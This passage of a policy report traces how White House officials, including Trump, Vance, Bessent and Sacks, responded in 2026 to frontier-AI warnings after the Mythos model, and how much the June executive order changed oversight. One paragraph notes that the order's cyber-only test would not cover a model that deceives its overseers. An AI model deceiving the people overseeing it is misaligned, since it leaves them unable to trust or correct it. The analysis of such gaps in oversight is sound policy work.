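His September answer is also hard to reconcile with what he told Trump in May. If a 90-day review endangered the American lead over China, a voluntary halt by the two leading American companies would endanger it more. The positions are consistent only if he objects mainly to the government's part in a delay and not to the delay itself. That is a respectable view, because a company can reverse its own decision much faster than Washington can close an agency. But it makes the race with China less important to his case than he suggested in May.

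Trump was even more dismissive. He said that same Monday that all the country needed was a "SMART PRESIDENT", according to CBS News' *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders*.

### Where the officials stood by December

Trump does not appear to have changed his position since. At the start of December 2026 he had not publicly backed compulsory testing, and the June order still left testing up to developers. Sacks, who still advised him as co-chair of the science council, had also rejected the tougher rules Amodei proposed in November.

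Vance's position is less clear. Mythos alarmed him enough that he called the chief executives together, yet some of his staff reportedly helped stop the May order. He is not known to have said since then that AI poses dangers beyond hacking and misuse, or that he regrets the Paris speech.

Bessent and Wiles had done the most to get an order signed. Bessent also wanted to explore a similar arrangement with China for advanced AI, and WIRED reported that the June order freed him to begin. The idea went well beyond anything in the administration's 2025 policy, though a deal between two governments differs from the global governance Kratsios had rejected at the United Nations.

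### Did the government change its mind?

Some observers thought the administration had moved toward closer oversight of AI. The law firm Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026) argued that the core of the draft, including classified government review of frontier models, had survived the objections. A comparison with early 2025 supports this view. Trump revoked Biden's order requiring developers to report on their most powerful models, then 16 months later signed one inviting them to submit those models for inspection. The White House had also restricted access to Mythos, although Biden's order had given it no specific power to do so.

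CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* concluded nearly the opposite, that Mythos had done "very little to change the overall approach". It noted that the major developers already had testing agreements with CAISI, so the order mostly extended an existing practice to more agencies. It also argued that the order gave Treasury and Wiles roles that needed more technical expertise than they had.

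The order's scope supports a narrower version of CSIS's view, that officials accepted the danger of hacking but kept rejecting the wider warnings. The NSA's test measures only "advanced cyber capabilities". A model that could help design a biological virus, or that deceived the people overseeing it, would not count as a covered frontier model unless it was also exceptionally good at hacking. CAISI can test for some of those dangers under its own agreements, but the order adds no provisions on them. When employees and executives warned in the summer and autumn about AI that improves itself, Trump and Sacks proposed no new role for the government.

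Accepting the cyber risk was a smaller change for the administration than it looked in April. The Action Plan had named cyberattacks as a danger of frontier models in July 2025, and Lutnick had told CAISI to concentrate on "demonstrable risks", with cybersecurity first on his list. The danger from Mythos was more demonstrable than any in earlier warnings, because a programmer could use the OpenBSD flaw to crash a machine and then write a fix.

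Still, people in the government disagreed. According to TechCentral.ie's *Division in the White House after Trump scraps executive order on AI* (2026), officials told Politico after the May cancellation that there were three camps in the West Wing. One wanted lighter regulation to compete with China, and others were more cautious. Frazier and Rozenshtein counted Bessent among those who took the risks of frontier models seriously. His publicly known concerns are mostly about banks and infrastructure, so he may have changed his mind about the urgency of the cyber threat but not about extinction.

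Hacking may be difficult to separate from the wider warnings. Anthropic attributes Mythos's hacking ability to its general skill at coding and reasoning, and those skills also help an AI do AI research. A government that tests only for hacking would detect one effect of improvement in those skills and would have to rely on the companies to report the others.
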